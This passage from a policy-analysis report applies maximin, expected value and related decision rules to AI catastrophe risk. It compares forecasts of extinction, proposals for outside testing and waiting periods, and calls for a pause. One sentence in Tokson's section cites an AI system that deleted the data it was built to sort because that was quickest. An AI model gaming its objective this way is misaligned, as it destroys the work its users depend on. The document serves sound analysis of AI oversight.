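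The formula suggests another way to understand qualified maximin. Sunstein asks officials how bad the worst case is and what they would lose by avoiding it, which are rough estimates of L and C. He most favors maximin when L is very large and C is modest, so C/L is low. If a precaution costs 1 and avoids a loss of 1,000, an official who thinks the probability of the loss is at least 0.1% will make the same choice as one who follows qualified maximin. If the precaution costs 900, the breakeven probability is 90%, and Sunstein would no longer be comfortable with the rule.

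Qualified maximin may therefore be expected-value reasoning by officials who assume that the probability of a catastrophe is above some low minimum. A defender could answer that these officials only refuse to assume that the probability is below the minimum. That shifts the burden of proof to opponents of the precaution, who would have to show that the danger is remote enough to ignore. In the example above, however, both officials pay for the precaution.

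### Which threats are realistic

The probability needed to justify a precaution of fixed cost approaches zero as the possible loss grows. If the precaution costs 1 and the possible loss is a billion, any probability above one in a billion is enough. Almost any imaginable disaster might then justify a precaution, so officials need a way to exclude fanciful threats. Gardiner required threats to be "realistic," but Sunstein objected that this requirement already implies some knowledge of probabilities.

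The objection can be taken further. If officials dismiss every threat with a probability below one in a million, the uncertainty about the remaining threats is bounded, because each has a probability of at least one in a million. Expected value then favors any precaution that costs less than a millionth of the loss it would prevent, so maximin is unnecessary for these inexpensive precautions.

Gardiner might reply that "realistic" describes the evidence for a threat, not its probability. Daniel Farber, an environmental law scholar at Berkeley, proposed a test of this kind for US agencies in Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty*. Under the test, which sets no minimum probability, agencies would consider even catastrophic outcomes they thought unlikely, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and it did not rest on "pure conjecture."

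Officials can apply such a test without calculating odds, which makes it more useful than Gardiner's single word. But it still relies partly on probability. People dismiss conjectures largely because they think most of them are false. An agency that spends money only on threats with scientific support is acting as if those threats are more likely to matter.

Sunstein finds a hidden judgment of this sort in Elster's 1983 defense of applying maximin to nuclear power. Elster wrote that doubts about sun, wind and water made them no more than "interesting side options." Sunstein asks what implicit probability lay behind that sentence. The later history of solar and wind power suggests that a decision can go wrong when people choose which possibilities to include, before they apply maximin.

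### Farber's weighting of best and worst cases

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an "α-precautionary principle" that takes account of the best case as well as the worst. It adapts a rule that the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1951. Officials choose a weight α between 0 and 1 for the worst outcome and give the rest to the best outcome:

value of an option = α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome.

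The rule is maximin when α is 1 and maximax when α is 0. Officials have to identify the best and worst outcomes plausible enough to consider and decide how pessimistic to be in balancing them.

The rule gives a definite answer to Sunstein's choice between an option that leads to 10 or −5 and one that leads to 15 or −6. The first has a value of 10 − 15α and the second has a value of 15 − 21α, so the first is better only if α exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. This is also the breakeven probability of the bad outcome when it is equally likely under both options. With only two outcomes, α is used in the calculation as a probability would be, although Farber interprets it as a degree of pessimism rather than a belief about what will happen.

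For climate change, Farber first supposes that the worst case costs $1 trillion, the best case costs nothing and α is 0.5. Society should then be willing to spend $500 billion to avoid the danger. He next considers a worst case of $1,000 trillion, to represent the end of civilization, and a best case in which warming brings a benefit of $1 trillion. Even if α is only 0.01, the cost of doing nothing is 0.01 × $1,000 trillion − 0.99 × $1 trillion, or about $9 trillion. (Farber takes the larger loss from an estimate of 10¹⁶ dollars, which is actually $10,000 trillion. Using that figure would raise the result to about $99 trillion.)

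Farber concludes that even optimists should support a serious investment in reducing emissions, but this holds only for a wide range of weights, not all. In his second example, the cost of doing nothing falls to zero when the weight α is about 0.1%. An official who thought the end of civilization much less likely than that could reasonably ask why it should receive a weight of 1%.

Farber reaches a different conclusion about nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a meter. It might lead to new cancer treatments and cheap clean water, but some nanomaterials damage the lungs of mice and the brains of fish. Because the best case is so good, he would let research continue while restricting uses that expose the public to nanomaterials until more is known about the risks. Under maximin, these possible benefits would not count, though they are the kind of "miracles"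 Sunstein worries about losing.

The main advantage of Farber's version over Sunstein's is that officials must state how cautious they are. Farber suggests that the White House could set a standard α and ask agencies to explain any departures from it. But no evidence can show that a particular α is correct, and the result may depend even more on which worst case officials consider plausible. In the climate example, Farber's second worst case is a thousand times as large as his first.

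In a later paper, *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool," especially when precautions are expensive. He still likes the α-rule but finds no consensus on any single method. One alternative is to average the probability estimates, with extra weight on the pessimistic ones, but this requires officials to say how likely each estimate is to be right. Another, called robust decision making, uses computer models to test a policy under hundreds or thousands of assumptions. Analysts find the conditions in which the policy fails, redesign it and test it again.

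### The case for stricter precaution

Not all of Sunstein's critics think he is too cautious. In a 2014 working paper, *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues argue for banning some activities unless scientists are nearly certain they are safe. They limit this rule to "ruin," meaning harm that spreads through a whole system and allows no recovery, such as human extinction. For local or reversible harm, they accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would therefore permit small amounts of nuclear power but severely restrict genetically modified crops, whose genes can spread into wild plants around the world.

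They argue that small risks of ruin add up. If an activity has a probability p of causing ruin each time, the probability of ruin after n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 10,000, that probability reaches 63% after 10,000 attempts and over 99% after 50,000. Each attempt may look reasonable on its own, but a society that keeps accepting such risks will eventually be destroyed.

This is a good reason not to judge each risk in isolation. It does not show that ruin is inevitable whenever a society accepts any risk, because the result depends on the risk staying the same. If a technology has a 1% chance of causing ruin in its first decade, and that chance halves every decade after that, the total chance of ruin stays below 2%. Better safety measures might reduce the risk in this way.

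Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is an infinite loss because its effects last forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. Their rule therefore applies even when the probability is known and tiny, a case in which Sunstein would use cost-benefit analysis.

The argument from infinite loss has the same problem that Sunstein found in the strong precautionary principle. If allowing a new crop has some chance of causing ruin, banning it may too, perhaps through famine and war. Both choices then have an infinite expected loss, so expected value cannot rank them. Extinction would be an immense loss, but it may be a finite one if humanity would not have lasted forever anyway.

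Taleb and colleagues reject the appeal to famine, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They think hunger results mainly from bad policy, and that removing a source of danger is usually safer than adding a new technology. They also criticize Sunstein for describing trust in nature as a false belief that nature is benign. They trust nature because life has survived trillions of small variations over about three billion years.

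The same record is part of their answer to the charge of paralysis. They treat some everyday risks as having practically zero probability because the planet has survived so many of them. They add that the harm from an individual crossing a road is limited in scale, since one pedestrian's death does not spread to everyone else. The first argument is a judgment about probability, and even the strictest rule for avoiding ruin requires such a judgment to determine which dangers can be ignored.

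## What the rule implies for AI risk

Sunstein mentions artificial intelligence several times in his 2024 essay but never analyzes it at length. He asks how likely AI is to cause "horrific harm" within the next 50 years, and offers 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% as possible answers. Nobody can choose among them by counting past cases, and he sees no better basis for a Bayesian to choose. He also distrusts the comforting thought that earlier inventions did no such harm. Keynes described that habit in 1937, when he wrote that people treat the present as a better guide to the future than experience justifies.

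Sunstein thinks breakeven analysis may be enough for some uses of AI, but it fails when the possible harms include extinction. He warns that removing every worst case associated with AI would also give up "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. Yet he includes AI among the problems for which strong protective measures are reasonable. He does not name the measures, and he does not appear to have applied maximin to AI since. His later book *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), the subject of Scaling Laws' *Cass Sunstein on What AI Can and Cannot Do*, is about what algorithms can and cannot predict.

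### Estimates of catastrophe

Many people do offer probabilities. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He considered current risks low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*. Two months later the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, whether through death, enslavement or a related war. Wennerberg (2026) quotes his post in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*

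The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more systematic exercise in late 2022, a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The expert forecasters' median was 0.38%. The tournament took place before most of the progress that now alarms researchers. All these figures describe different events over different periods, so it makes no sense to average them.

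An official who trusted any of the numbers would not need maximin. Even 0.38% of eight billion people is about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify very large spending on any measure likely to reduce the danger.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe at all. Like Knight's manufacturer, forecasters of AI catastrophe lack a set of similar cases to count. No one can infer from the extinction of animal species or the Industrial Revolution how likely people are to lose control of a superintelligent machine. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike without having seen one, by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts and applying physics, but AI forecasters have no comparable theory.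 They have only their own judgment, which people might trust if the forecasters had been right about other things.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a good forecasting record is not enough. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Showing reliably that the other forecaster was better would take roughly 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring method and about a trillion under another.

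*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities partly because they make people accountable for their predictions about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for milestones such as test results and economic effects. But accurate forecasts of those milestones would not show whether a forecaster exaggerates remote dangers.

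Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, like Sunstein, hold that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, but their advice differs from his. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible." *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends making society more resilient and reducing uncertainty, and warns that drastic measures could do great harm if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies. They place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom, whereas the Wingspread Declaration places it on the proponents of a potentially harmful activity.

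Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case that estimates of the probability of extinction are unreliable, but this does not establish that the risk is small. They also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, and a commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the probabilities are so unreliable. Their preferred policies also avoid the difficult choice, because they would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. Anyone can accept such policies, just as anyone would pay Sunstein's $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Governments disagree about measures that would be wasteful if the danger is tiny and essential if it is not.

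### Harms that nobody has listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI is a harder case than Knightian uncertainty because nobody can list all the possible disasters, a condition this report calls ignorance. Drug regulators, by contrast, may not know how likely a new medicine is to damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does.

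The paper uses a simple insurance model to show what is missing. Total losses over a period are

X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N,

where N is the number of disasters and each Z is the loss from one of them. An insurer needs probabilities for N and for the size of the losses, and cannot estimate the losses without some idea of what might go wrong.

Carpenter and colleagues therefore propose that teams write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability and cost of each. Repeating the exercise would gradually lengthen the list of imagined disasters. Their precedent is a US terrorism insurance program, which in 2024 asked insurers about a hypothetical car bomb spreading radioactive cesium across Atlanta. The instructions specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter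 (2026) urges the federal government to run a similar exercise for severe AI risks.

The precedent supports only half of the proposal, because in the Atlanta question insurers were asked what the bomb would cost them, not how likely it was. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can supply a probability for AI risks. Still, better estimates of losses would help officials answer Sunstein's question about how bad the worst case is.

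An incomplete list of possible outcomes is a bigger problem for expected value than for maximin. Officials cannot fully calculate expected value when some outcomes are unknown, whereas to apply maximin they need only the worst outcome of each option, and human extinction is already on the list for AI. But a ban on AI may also have bad consequences that nobody has thought of. Ignorance of these outcomes is therefore a clearer reason to fund research and prefer reversible measures than to ban AI permanently.

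### Tokson's argument and the dangers of restraint

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) used maximin to argue for regulating AI. He called AI a "prime example" of a technology that warrants the rule, because its development is uncertain and, by his account of a recent survey, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He supported California's proposed SB 1047 as a small first step. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models.

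Tokson also answered Narayanan and Kapoor. He divided human extinction by AI into three parts: people build a system more capable than humans, its goals conflict with theirs, and the conflict destroys humanity. Each part has precedents. Computers already beat people at chess and Go. One AI system, built to sort data quickly, found that the quickest method was to delete it. Humans have raised the extinction rate of other species to between 100 and 1,000 times its historical level. Tokson would estimate a probability for each part and multiply them.

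Multiplying probabilities also compounds their errors. For example, invented probabilities of 40%, 20% and 12.5% multiply to 1%. If each is half its true value, the correct result is 8%, and if each is twice its true value, the correct result is 0.125%. Tokson's precedents meet the test Farber proposed for US agencies, because they show that the danger is more than conjecture, but they leave its probability very uncertain.

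A larger problem is that maximin does not justify the law Tokson supports. He says regulation is justified if it "reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk." Basic safety requirements might make a catastrophe less likely, but they would not make it impossible, and maximin ignores likelihood. Tokson's case for modest regulation makes more sense as an argument from expected value with rough probabilities. He nearly says so when he accepts that regulation might be wrong if its uncertain costs outweigh its uncertain benefits.

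*The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) argues the opposite. It says that regulators could not tell which lines of research are dangerous, so their rules would hold back useful work. It adds that national rules might help rogue nations overtake democracies, and that an international ban would be difficult or impossible to verify. The chapter recommends subsidizing safe AI instead. Part of its argument is that the threats are neither imminent nor probable. Sunstein questioned this kind of probability judgment in Elster, and Hubinger's and Shlegeris's estimates show that some specialists now reject this one.

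The point about rivals does not depend on that judgment, and it matters for maximin because restraint has worst cases too. A country that stops developing AI might leave the lead to a government that builds it with fewer safeguards or uses it to dominate others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave this reason for building AI, writing that abstaining either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but a government following maximin would still have to consider the risk of a rival taking the lead.

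### Three policies compared

Suppose a government can leave advanced AI without special rules, require outside testing with short waits, or ban further development indefinitely. These payoffs are invented to show how the decision rules differ:

| Policy | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No special rules | 100 | −1,000 |
| Outside testing with short waits | 95 | −1,000 |
| Indefinite ban | 0 | −50 |

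Testing loses 5 points because it delays useful products. Its worst outcome is the same as with no rules, since a dangerous system might pass the tests.

Maximin selects the ban because its worst outcome is −50, which is better than −1,000. Testing makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a ban were impossible, maximin would therefore rank testing and no rules equally, even if testing prevented 99 catastrophes out of 100.

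Sunstein's two questions require officials to consider more information. The worst case without a ban is 950 points worse than the worst case with one, which favors the ban. But the ban gives up a possible 100 points. That is much less than 950, though it might include cures for major diseases, and Sunstein is most comfortable with maximin when the potential gains do not differ hugely. Officials would have to judge whether the ban gives up too much.

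The two questions are less useful for comparing testing with having no rules. Both options have the same worst case, and testing has a slightly lower best case, so someone looking only at payoffs would see no reason to test. Farber's α-rule has the same defect, because it ranks testing below having no rules at every weight except complete pessimism.

An expected value calculation can include the benefit of testing only if officials make some assumption about how well testing works. If p is the probability of catastrophe with no special rules, and testing halves it, the expected value is 100 − 1,100p with no rules and 95 − 547.5p with testing. The ban's expected value is between 0 and −50, depending on how likely its own bad outcome is.

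| Probability with no rules | No special rules | Testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94.5 | 92.3 | 0 to −50 |
| 5% | 45 | 67.6 | 0 to −50 |
| 10% | −10 | 40.3 | 0 to −50 |
| 30% | −230 | −69.3 | 0 to −50 |

Having no special rules is best when p is below about 0.9%, and testing is best from there up to at least 17%. The ban is certain to be best only above about 26%. If testing reduced the probability of catastrophe by only a tenth, it would beat having no rules only when p was above about 4.4%.

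The thresholds depend heavily on the invented payoffs. If catastrophe were valued at −1,000,000, perhaps because it would prevent all future generations from existing, the ban would beat testing at any probability of catastrophe above about 0.03%. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should decide what people do.

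Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule keeps some of maximin's caution but also counts the reduction in risk from testing. If officials know only that p lies between 1% and 20%, the lowest expected value is −120 with no rules, −14.5 with testing and −50 with a ban, so they would choose testing. They would still need to defend the range and the assumption that testing halves the danger.

If a ban might let a dangerous rival cause the same catastrophe, the ban's worst outcome is also −1,000. All three policies then tie under maximin, as crossing the street and staying at home did. Expected value can still rank them. If the chance of catastrophe were 5% under the ban, the chance under testing would have to exceed about 13% for the ban to be better.

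### Testing, waits and calls for a halt

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the most advanced development. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for the company's own AI research. Anthropic is starting with a voluntary 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

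Sunstein does not appear to have commented on this plan or on the calls for a halt, so the verdicts here are inferences from his test. The plan resembles the testing option in the invented example. Amodei accepts that nobody can reduce the risks to precisely zero, so the worst case remains possible and the plan is no improvement under plain maximin. Sunstein also asks what people would lose, and the plan does well on that question because it preserves most of AI's benefits. In that example, testing is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about half a percentage point, so someone who thinks the danger is substantial needs only modest confidence in the tests to favor them.

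But the waits may accomplish little by themselves. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable. Amodei had argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The waits would do more good if evaluators used them to find dangerous models and the government could then keep those models out of use.

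Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks slowing down is not enough. He compares AI developers to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who has no idea where the edge is and needs to stop the car. The comparison supports maximin because the driver loses almost nothing by stopping. Rawls required this condition, and Sunstein thinks real policies rarely meet it. The comparison also leaves out other drivers, who might keep going. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build AI first.

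In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

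This plan is easier to defend by Sunstein's test than an indefinite ban. The government could reverse it, which limits the benefits people would lose, and an agreement would address the danger that a rival takes over. If the plan lasted for years, people would still lose much more than under Amodei's waits. Whether the extra safety is worth that loss depends largely on how likely China is to agree and comply, a probability that maximin leaves out.
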